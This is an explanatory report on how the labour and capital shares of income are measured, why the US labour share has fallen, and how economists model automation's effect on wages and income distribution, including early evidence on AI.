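# Capital's Share of Income, Automation and Redistribution: Why the Share Matters and How Policies Have Been Modelled

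## What are the labour share and the capital share?

The labour share is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for work, as wages, benefits and part of what the self-employed earn. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms. Economists have studied this division since Adam Smith, and for much of the twentieth century they thought it was nearly constant. John Maynard Keynes noted its stability in 1939, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor made it the first of his "stylised facts" about growth. Economists no longer assume this. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, counted more than 12,000 works from a single decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline", and concluded that economists still lacked a firm understanding of why the share had fallen.

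The division matters because wages are the main way people receive income today. Employees' pay made up 68.3% of American private income in the second quarter of 2026, after depreciation and taxes on production and company profits, according to DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. Nearly every adult can do some paid work, while most people own little capital. If AI systems and robots took over much of the work, output could grow while less of it reached most households as wages. Ownership of capital or transfers from the state would then have to provide the income that wages provide now.

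### One firm's accounts

A furniture maker with ten employees, for example, sells $1.5 million of tables in a year and buys $500,000 of wood, glue and electricity from other firms. The difference, $1 million, is its value added. Leaving taxes aside, the firm's accounts divide that sum as follows.

| Item | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | $600,000 | The ten employees' work |
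| Depreciation | $150,000 | The year's wear on workshop, machines and software |
| Interest | $40,000 | A bank loan of $500,000 |
| Ground rent | $60,000 | The lease of the land under the workshop |
| Profit | $150,000 | What remains for the firm's owners |

The labour share here is 60% and the capital share is 40%. To get national figures, statisticians add up value added across the economy. A firm's value added excludes what it bought from other firms, so the wood is counted only once, at the sawmill. The total is gross domestic income, which in theory equals gross domestic product (GDP). The national labour share is all pay for work divided by that total.

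The national labour share is an average over very different industries. In 2014 employees' pay was 22% of value added in American mining and 74% in professional and business services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017). When mining grows faster than professional and business services, the national labour share falls even if no firm changes how it pays its workers.

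Real accounts also include items that the furniture maker's do not. In DiSalvo and York's breakdown, 50.4 cents of each dollar of US gross domestic income went to employees, nearly 17 cents to after-tax profits, interest and rents, and a similar amount to depreciation. Another 6.7 cents went to proprietors and partners, 7 cents to taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs, and 2.8 cents to corporate income tax.

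### Choices that change the figure

Depreciation is nobody's income, since it only pays for replacing what has worn out. Subtracting it leaves the furniture maker with $850,000 of net income, and the labour share rises from 60% gross to 70.6% net. The gross share can also change while the net share stays the same. If the firm switches to computer-controlled cutters that wear out quickly, depreciation might rise to $250,000 and value added to $1.1 million, while employees and owners receive exactly what they did before. The gross labour share would then drop to 54.5%, but the net share would stay at 70.6%. Grossman and Oberfield point out that economies have been moving in this direction, because computers and software lose their value faster than older kinds of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends the gross measure for asking whether pay keeps up with productivity, and the net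 measure for asking how far workers share in what people can consume. The net share is therefore usually better for questions about distribution.

A second problem is how to count software. American statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on it as an input, like wood, and now treat it as investment. If the furniture maker spent $50,000 on software, under the old rule its value added would be $950,000 and its labour share 63.2%, even though the same people earned the same pay.

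Taxes on production are neither labour nor capital income. A tariff, for example, is part of the price a customer pays, but no worker or owner receives it. The economist Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), argues that theory requires subtracting such taxes from the total before calculating the shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves them in, so higher tariffs automatically lower its measure of the labour share. DiSalvo and York also subtract the corporate income tax, which is more debatable because that tax is paid out of profits that would otherwise go to owners. Adding it back lowers their labour share from 68.3% to about 66%.

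The labour share also depends on which parts of the economy are counted. The Bureau's headline figure, 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, covers only the nonfarm business sector, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It leaves out government and non-profit bodies because of how their output is valued. A state school does not sell its lessons, so statisticians value them largely by what the teachers earn, and the labour share there comes out close to 100% whatever happens. The figure also leaves out owner-occupied housing. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would otherwise pay, 3.6 cents of every dollar in the breakdown above, and count it as capital income, although much of it goes to people who live mainly on wages. In a whole-economy figure, government and non-profit bodies push the labour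 share up and owner-occupied housing pushes it down.

The hardest choice is how to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. A plumber's earnings are partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and nobody records the two separately. Statisticians call the sum mixed income. In *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output* (2026), a study of an economy with many such workers, the income that own-account workers report includes the return on their vehicles, tools and premises.

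Say that the plumber works 2,000 hours and earns $80,000 after materials and wear on the van.

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. At $30 an hour, $60,000 is labour income and $20,000 is capital income.
- An alternative, the asset approach, starts from the equipment. If the van and tools are worth $50,000 and corporations earn 8% on their capital, then $4,000 is capital income and $76,000 is labour income.
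- The World Inequality Database counts a flat 70% of net mixed income as labour income, as *Capital growth since the 19th century* (2026) explains. That makes $56,000.
- The Penn World Table, a standard source for comparing countries, splits mixed income in the same proportion as the rest of the economy where it has the data, according to *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024).

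The first rule can produce nonsense. If the plumber has a bad year and earns $50,000, it still assigns $60,000 to labour, which leaves a return of minus $10,000 on the van. The rule gave a negative return for American proprietors as a group in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987. Refinements help, but estimates of their effect differ. The OECD paper *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates* matched self-employed Americans to employees of the same sex, age group, education and industry, which raised the estimated labour share of the whole economy by 2.5 percentage points. Economists at the Bureau matched by occupation in the nonfarm business sector and found an average difference of 0.27 points. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, concluded that no method of splitting this income has a particular claim to accuracy.

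The treatment of self-employment income matters most in comparisons between countries. Poor countries seemed to have lower labour shares than rich ones until Douglas Gollin showed in 2002 that the pattern came from counting only employees' pay as labour income in places where much of the population is self-employed.

Restricting the figure to corporations excludes unincorporated self-employed people, but owners who work in their own corporations can still often choose whether to take their income as salary or as profit, and tax rules influence that choice. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, studied American firms that moved to legal forms in which profit passes straight to the owners' personal tax returns. They attribute one-third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this shift.

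Pay in shares is labour income that can be counted as capital income. An engineer who accepts stock options in place of salary earns them by working, but the accounts record the options as pay only when the engineer exercises them, and some pay of this kind is never recorded as labour income. While this form of pay is spreading, the accounts understate wages and overstate profits.

Definitions alone can change the measured labour share by several percentage points. The Bureau's headline series was around 63% in the late twentieth century, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The Bureau also publishes a second series, which measures labour's share of the combined cost of labour and capital and splits proprietors' income differently. That series was 67.7% in 2000, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* table.

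### What the capital share contains

The furniture maker's capital share of $400,000 includes different kinds of payment. Depreciation accounts for $150,000. Part of the remaining $250,000 is the normal return, which is the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile given its risk. The bank would not have lent without its $40,000 of interest. The owners have $1 million of their own money in the firm, and if they could earn 9% on an equally risky investment, they need $90,000 to keep their money in the firm. The normal return is therefore $130,000.

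The remaining $120,000 is rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to make an activity happen. The $60,000 for the land is rent in both this sense and the everyday one, because the land would exist whether or not anyone paid for it. The last $60,000 of profit is also rent, and economists often call it pure profit. It may come from a patented design or a lack of nearby competitors. The distinction matters a good deal for taxation because the firm would keep making tables if it lost its pure profit, but nobody would build the next workshop without the normal return.

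Company accounts do not record the normal return. If the owners' money could earn 12% elsewhere, the pure profit would fall from $60,000 to $30,000 without any change in the accounts. The same uncertainty affects estimates for whole economies. *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) puts pure profit at around 18% of American GDP throughout 1970–2020, assuming that the listed firms in its database represent all companies. With labour at 62% in 2020, that leaves about a fifth of GDP for depreciation and the normal return. Simcha Barkai, whose work Grossman and Oberfield review, estimated the cost of capital from interest rates and found that the unexplained remainder had grown since interest rates began falling from their peak. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman call this remainder "factorless income". They tested whether it was a return on unmeasured capital, monopoly profit, or an error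 in the assumed return on capital. They found no explanation fully satisfactory, though an error in the assumed return came closest. Estimates of how much of the capital share is rent are therefore less certain than estimates of the capital share itself.

### Marginal products and market power

The standard explanation for why the ten employees get $600,000 uses the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital when everything else stays the same. Suppose the firm would produce $940,000 of value added with nine carpenters and produces $1 million with ten, so the tenth adds $60,000. An eleventh would add only $55,000, because more carpenters would be sharing the same machines. If the going wage is $60,000, the firm hires the tenth and stops there. At a lower wage, firms would want more carpenters than there are and would bid the wage back up.

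Since the carpenters are interchangeable, each earns what the tenth adds, which is $60,000. Average value added per carpenter is $100,000, so the remaining $40,000 per carpenter, or $400,000 in total, goes to capital, making the capital share 40%. The same logic applies to machines, which the firm buys until the last one just covers its cost. A carpenter's marginal product depends on what else is available to do the job, so it doesn't measure effort or merit and can fall without any loss of skill. How far a growing stock of machines changes the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour.

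When firms have market power, pay no longer matches marginal product. Suppose the firm is the only furniture maker in the region. The tenth carpenter's tables would still sell for $60,000, but to find buyers the firm would have to cut the price of all its tables and would earn $10,000 less from the others, so the tenth carpenter is worth only $50,000 to it. If most employers are in this position, they hire fewer workers and wages settle below the value of what the last worker produces.

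Power over wages works similarly. A firm that is the only employer in town might pay nine carpenters $55,000 each. To attract a tenth, it must offer $57,000 and raise the other nine to the same wage. The tenth would then cost $57,000 plus $18,000 in raises, which is more than the $60,000 of output the tenth would add. So the firm stays at nine and pays each of them less than the ninth adds to output. In both cases the gap goes to profits, which raises the capital share without any change in technology. A rising capital share on its own is therefore weak evidence of automation.

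### Shares, levels and wealth

The labour share can fall while wages rise. If the furniture maker's value added doubled to $2 million and the wage bill for the same ten people rose to $900,000, the labour share would drop from 60% to 45%, but each employee would earn 50% more. The economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the change in the labour share is roughly pay growth minus both inflation and productivity growth.

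Recent American figures illustrate the rule. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the nonfarm business sector rose by 48.8%, output per hour by 20% and the price of that output by 32.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures imply that the labour share fell by about 6.6% relative to its 2017 level, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 56%. Yet hourly pay rose by 9.2% after consumer price inflation, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling real pay. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) includes the same caution alongside its headline figure, which puts employee pay at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Average hourly pay and the labour share both include chief executives' salaries as well as cleaners', so either can rise while most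 workers fall behind.

Income is a flow measured over a period, while wealth is a stock measured at a moment. The furniture maker's owners have $1 million of wealth in the firm and draw $150,000 a year in income from it. If investors came to expect higher profits and the stake rose in value to $1.5 million, the owners would be $500,000 richer, but national income would not change.

Confusing capital income with the cash paid out to investors leads to mistakes. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, written for a technology-policy think tank, notes that between early 2015 and early 2026 American dividends and interest payments grew by 52%, wages and salaries by 68%, and the profits that companies kept for reinvestment by 168%. Long takes this as a sign that shareholders have not been pulling ahead. But retained profits still belong to shareholders, who gain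 through a more valuable company instead of cash.

### The Gini coefficient

Factor shares describe kinds of income, and a separate measure is needed for inequality between people. The usual one is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. For $n$ people with incomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean income $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

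The coefficient is the average gap between two people's incomes, divided by twice the mean income. The average covers every possible pairing, including each person with themselves, which counts as a gap of zero. Four people with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have an average gap of 12.5 and a mean of 25, so the coefficient is 0.25. If one of them had all 100, it would be 0.75. In a large population, one person having all the income would put it very near 1. The formula also works for wealth.

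A fall in the labour share can raise the Gini coefficient when capital is unequally owned. Suppose four people earn equal wages in an economy with a total income of 100, and one of them also owns all the capital. With a labour share of 60%, their incomes are 15, 15, 15 and 55, and the Gini coefficient is 0.30. If the labour share falls to 40%, their incomes become 10, 10, 10 and 70, and the coefficient rises to 0.45. If all four owned equal parts of the capital, each would receive 25 in both cases, and the coefficient would stay at 0.

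## Has labour's share fallen, and has AI caused it?

American workers received 52.8% of nonfarm business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The Bureau had first estimated 52.9%. It also revised its first-quarter figure from 54.1% (Indeed Hiring Lab) to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026).

The share used to be much higher. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a speech that it normally ranged from 60% to 65% between the Second World War and early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960 and a range of mostly 54% to 57% since 2010. The share was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*), so it has fallen by about 11 percentage points since then,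 roughly seven of them by 2010. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 and thinks it sped up after the pandemic (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

Labour's share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that unit labour costs, or pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Labour's share therefore fell unless prices dropped at least as fast. Employees' pay also fell as a fraction of gross domestic income, from 50.4% in DiSalvo and York's breakdown to 49.6%. International Business Times expects 2026 to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that fraction is below half.

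### Why other sources put the share near 60%

International databases usually show an American labour share close to 60%. They cover the whole economy, including government and non-profit bodies, where nearly all measured output is pay. Many also exclude taxes on production from the total.

In DiSalvo and York's breakdown, employees received 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income. Counting 70% of proprietors' 6.7 cents as pay, as the World Inequality Database does, brings labour income to 55.1 cents. Subtracting the 7 cents of production taxes leaves 93 cents, and 55.1 is 59% of 93. So a share of 59% and the Bureau's 52.8% can both be right for the same quarter, but a chart that switches from the first measure to the second will show a fall caused only by the switch.

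### Other rich countries

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) examined 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. The labour share trended down in 42 of them, and across the world's corporations it fell by about five percentage points. The International Monetary Fund's *Understanding the Downward Trend in Labor Income Shares* (2017) found that the share in advanced economies was almost four points lower than in 1970.

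Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, doubt that these figures are comparable. American corporate accounts exclude the self-employed and most housing, while those of many other countries include a good deal of both. After Gutiérrez and Piton adjusted for this difference, the labour share was fairly stable in the major advanced economies other than the United States. This is hard to explain by technology alone, since computers and industrial robots became cheaper everywhere. If only the American share fell, American markets or institutions probably contributed.

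### Competing explanations

Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that firms replaced labour with computers and machinery as these became cheaper. They estimate that the price of investment goods fell by about a quarter relative to consumer goods, and that this explains roughly half of the global decline in labour's share. Their result depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25. At that elasticity, with wages held fixed, a 25% fall in the cost of capital would lower a labour share of 64% to about 62%. At an elasticity of 0.7, the same fall would raise the share to about 66%, because firms would save more from the lower price than they spent on extra machines. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, and most other estimates are also below 1, so this explanation looks weak,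 at least for the United States.

**Automation.** Machines can also take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the labour share even when the elasticity is below 1. New tasks for people raise it. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimated both effects for American industries. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement by machines reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, and new tasks added back 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year, while new tasks added only 0.35%. Over those 30 years, the gap adds up to about a tenth of labour demand.

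But Acemoglu and Restrepo do not observe tasks directly, so they infer displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that changes in wages and capital costs cannot explain. This method would also count a fall caused by rising monopoly profits as displacement. They find more displacement in industries that adopted more robots and other automation technology, which supports their interpretation, but their totals are probably best taken as an upper estimate of automation's effect.

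**Large, high-profit firms.** The national labour share can fall when business shifts between firms, just as it can when business shifts between industries. Suppose ordinary firms pay 65% of their value added to workers and a few very productive ones pay 45%. If the productive firms grow from a fifth of the economy to half of it, the overall share drops from 61% to 55%. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, looked for this pattern in American census data from 1982 to 2012. They found that sales had become more concentrated in the largest firms, that the labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, and that most of the fall came from the growth of low-share firms, with little change at the average firm.

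Labour's share in manufacturing fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, yet the typical factory's labour share rose by about three points, according to *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2021). Automation spreading evenly across factories would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but automation at the firms that were gaining market share could. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted robots expanded at their competitors' expense while their own labour shares fell.

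**Market power.** Large firms may have grown because they were better, or because they faced less competition. If they faced less competition, they can charge a bigger markup, which is the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup at listed American firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. If nothing else changed, that rise would cut labour's share of sales by about a quarter. The actual decline was much smaller, so either something offset the markups or the estimate is too high. James Traina argued that it is too high in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018). When Traina counted marketing and management among the costs of production, most of the increase disappeared.

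**Weaker bargaining power.** Workers in unionised, large or highly profitable firms have often earned more than they could get elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, estimated that this extra pay fell from 12% of net value added in American non-financial corporations in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, enough to account for roughly the whole fall in those corporations' net labour share. Weaker bargaining power also fits the fact that unemployment could go lower than before without inflation picking up, which growing monopoly power would not produce by itself. However, the estimate of what workers could have earned elsewhere is open to doubt, because large firms may pay more partly for skills that surveys miss.

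**Trade.** When a firm moves its most labour-intensive work abroad, the part that stays at home has a lower labour share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, compared industries and found that greater exposure to imports could explain 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share over 25 years. Under standard trade theory, the labour share should have risen in the countries that took over the work, but Karabarbounis and Neiman found that it fell in China and Mexico too.

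These estimates cannot all be right as separate contributions, because half from cheaper capital, 85% from trade and all of it from lost bargaining power add up to well over 100%. The studies cover different periods and parts of the economy, and each mostly tests the explanation it proposes. The causes also overlap, since a firm that can credibly threaten to automate or move abroad has less need to give in to a union. For the United States, the growth of firms with low labour shares seems to be the best-documented part of the explanation, though it is much less clear why those firms grew.

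### How much of the fall is measurement?

In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) recalculated the American labour share with software, research and artistic works treated as current expenses, as in the older accounts, and found that the long-run decline disappeared.

The arithmetic is sound, but the decline could still reflect a real change. A firm that spends heavily on software owns something valuable, and its shareholders receive the return. The treatment of software matters less for the net labour share than for the gross one. Koh and colleagues show that the decline is closely tied to intangible capital, but they can't settle whether the owners of that capital have gained at workers' expense.

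In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) measured capital's share of income, net of depreciation, in seven large rich economies from 1948 onwards. The share rose over the whole period, but the entire increase came from housing. In the rest of the economy, it fell for some decades and then recovered. This undermines the idea that income has shifted steadily towards business owners since the war. However, housing cannot explain the fall in the Bureau's headline series, because that series excludes owner-occupied housing.

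Business owners' pay matters more for that series. Elsby and colleagues traced about a third of its decline, as it stood in 2013, to how the Bureau estimates the pay of the self-employed. Smith, Yagan and colleagues attribute a similar proportion of the corporate decline to owners taking their pay as profit. Andrew Atkeson's *Alternative facts regarding the labor share* (2020) reworked the American figures and found a much smaller long-run decline than the official one. Tariffs have probably also lowered the Bureau's figure recently, since new ones worth 1% of business income would reduce it by about half a point.

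Even so, a fall in labour's share in America since about 2000 remains after most of these corrections. If a third of the Bureau's 11-point drop were mislabelled pay, about seven points would remain. Barr also concludes, in the speech that EconoTimes covers, that a downward trend persists after adjustments. Profits give some independent support. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that the return on capital in non-financial corporations moved to a higher level after the pandemic, which changes in bookkeeping alone are unlikely to explain. The evidence for a decline before 2000, or for one in every rich country, is much weaker.

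### Evidence on AI

Most of the American decline came too early for AI to have caused it. About seven of the 11 points had gone by 2010, and generative AI came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the falling share to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

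The recent fall in labour's share is a better place to look for an effect of AI, but much of it came from rising prices. In the four quarters to mid-2026, hourly pay in the American business sector rose by 3.6%, output per hour by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures imply that the labour share fell by about 3% of its level, or 1.7 percentage points. Had prices risen by only 2.4%, as they did in 2025, the same pay and productivity growth would have lowered the share by about 1% of its level. Roytburg says oil drove the inflation. If AI is taking over a lot of work, productivity should be growing unusually fast, but its growth was close to the average since 1947.

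This does not rule out an effect from AI. Growth in hourly pay slowed from 5.4% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025 and 3.6% in the latest year, and employers who expect to automate may be offering smaller raises. An ordinary slowdown in hiring could also reduce pay growth, and the national figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Studies of workers have mostly found small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on either. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, found little evidence of economy-wide displacement in the United States by July 2026, but some evidence that young people were finding it harder to get a first job in certain occupations.

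Using American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. That is serious for those workers, but it would barely change the national labour share. If the group had received 2% of all pay and its pay had fallen by 13%, with output unchanged, a labour share of 53% would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. All of these studies mainly capture early adoption, and more capable systems could have larger effects.

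The most direct evidence on AI and the labour share comes from Europe. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) compared regional AI innovation, measured by patents, with labour shares since 2000. Each doubling of AI innovation lowered a region's labour share by 0.5% to 1.6% of its level. They estimate that AI may have taken between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points off an average share of 52%. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. For low-skilled workers, higher employment offset part of the fall in pay.

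These estimates are small next to the American decline. They rely on patents, which record where firms invent AI, but the jobs it affects may be in another region or country. Most of the period studied also came before generative AI. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can lower the labour share, but it is a poor guide to how much today's systems will lower it.

AI may already be lowering the American labour share in a way that employment studies would miss. A firm that sells AI chips or computing power can earn very large profits with a small workforce, so its growth lowers the national share even if none of its customers replace workers. Daco thinks AI has so far only increased concentration. Some of the extra capital income will also go towards replacing worn-out data-centre equipment, which lowers the gross labour share more than the net one. Barr thinks competition could turn AI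 into a cheap commodity. Sellers' profits would then shrink, which could reverse this part of the decline, but AI would also become cheaper for every firm that wanted to automate.

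## When does automation move income from workers to capital owners?

Automation can mean that firms buy more of the machines they already use, or that machines begin to do work that only people could do before. Economists usually describe the first change with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and the second by dividing production into tasks. Adding more of the same machines nearly always raises wages, while machines that take over tasks from people can lower them.

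### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker. Economists build this number into a model with the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

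Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $\sigma$ is the elasticity, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, $K^a L^{1-a}$.

If capital and labour each earn their marginal product, the return on a unit of capital is $r = a(Y/K)^{1/\sigma}$ and the wage is $w = (1-a)(Y/L)^{1/\sigma}$. Total capital income is $rK$ and total labour income is $wL$. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the capital share to the labour share:

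$$\frac{rK}{wL} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers the capital share. Owners have more machines, but the return on each machine falls by proportionally more. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the return falls more slowly than the number of machines grows, so the capital share rises.

Suppose an economy starts with the furniture maker's capital share of 40%, and capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same.

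| Elasticity | Output per worker | Return per unit of capital | Wage | New capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | −98% | +144% | 6% |
| 1 | +151% | −75% | +151% | 40% |
| 2 | +248% | −41% | +86% | 68% |

In the last row the exponent is ½, so the ratio of the shares rises by a factor of the square root of ten, from 0.67 to 2.1, and the capital share reaches 68%. Wages still rise by 86%, because workers receive 32% of output that is 3.5 times as large. In this model, more capital raises wages at any finite elasticity.

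An elasticity above 1 doesn't by itself take the capital share to 100%. With an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 180-fold for the share to reach 90%, and 22,000-fold for it to reach 99%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that investors may stop long before that, because they only add capital while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Suppose the return starts at 15% a year and investors need 8% to cover both. Capital per worker then stops growing after a roughly 20-fold increase, and the capital share settles at 75%. If investors needed less than 6%, accumulation would never stop, since the return in this example never falls below that. Albrecht adds that fast progress in AI makes last year's equipment obsolete, which raises the return investors need. But progress can also make new machines more productive,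 which works in the opposite direction.

### What the estimates show

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9. They argue that this average is too high, partly because journals favour some results over others and partly because many studies rely on comparisons between countries. After correcting for these and one other problem of method, they get 0.3. Oberfield and Raval built their estimate for American manufacturing, 0.5 to 0.7, from data on individual plants. It includes both changes in each plant's mix of machines and workers and shifts of business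 between plants with different mixes.

Estimates of the elasticity vary widely, but nearly all are below 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is an exception. The French economist Thomas Piketty also argued that the elasticity has long been above 1, so the capital share rises as the rich accumulate wealth. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past. They note that among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

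These estimates may not hold in the future, because they all come from machines that needed people. In Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer adds little when its owner has only two hands. A robot that runs, repairs and replaces itself doesn't have this limit, so the thousandth robot could be nearly as useful as the first. Trammell and Patel conclude that advanced AI and robotics will push the elasticity above 1. Data on past machines can't confirm or refute this, because the argument depends on what future machines would be able to do.

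Capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution. If the elasticity is as low as 0.5, a tenfold increase is enough to cut the capital share from 40% to 6%, but according to Trammell and Patel, the share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. The traditional explanation is that technology made each worker more productive, so capital grew no faster than the effective amount of labour. Task-based models offer the more concrete explanation that machines kept taking over new kinds of work.

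### Machines that take over tasks

Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present it in a simple form. Making a product requires a number of tasks. People do the tasks that nobody has automated, and machines do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task always receives the same fraction of income, however cheap it becomes. Apart from a constant, total output is then

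$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the general level of technology and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, but $\alpha$ now has a meaning and can change. The capital share equals $\alpha$, so it goes up whenever machines take over another task and doesn't respond to the number of machines.

An example economy has ten equally important tasks, ten workers and ten machines, and a machine gets as much of an automated task done as a worker would. Machines do four tasks and people do six, so the capital share is 40%. A worker costs 1.5 times as much as a machine. Then an invention lets machines do a fifth task. Before the invention, each automated task had 2.5 machines and each human task had 1.67 workers. Afterwards, each automated task has two machines and each human task has two workers. This more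 even spread raises output by only 2%, while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, so the wage falls by 15%.

If the economy had instead doubled its machines to 20 and left sanding to people, output and wages would both have risen by 32%. Investment in existing kinds of machines can therefore raise wages in the same economy where automation lowers them.

Automation can raise wages too. If the ten workers had started with 100 machines, a worker would have cost 15 times as much as a machine, and automating sanding would have saved far more. Output would have risen by 28%, more than the 20% needed to make up for labour's smaller share, so the wage would have risen by 7%.

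Acemoglu and Restrepo set out a more general version in *Automation and New Tasks*. They call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the rise in output from using cheaper machines the productivity effect. In their model the labour share is

$$s_L = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much of the work is done by people, and when the elasticity $\sigma$ is 1, it equals the share of tasks they perform. $R$ is the cost of capital and $W$ is the wage, and dividing them by $A_K$ and $A_L$ adjusts for how productive capital and labour are. The elasticity determines how the labour share responds to these prices. Automation lowers $\Gamma$, which reduces the labour share whether $\sigma$ is 0.5 or 2.

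Automation's effect on wages depends on the size of the productivity effect, which comes from the cost saving on the automated tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about "so-so" technologies, such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. The same machine does less harm to workers where labour is scarce and wages are high, because it saves more. They suggest this is why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States. Improving a machine that already does a task displaces nobody, so in their model it always increases the demand for labour.

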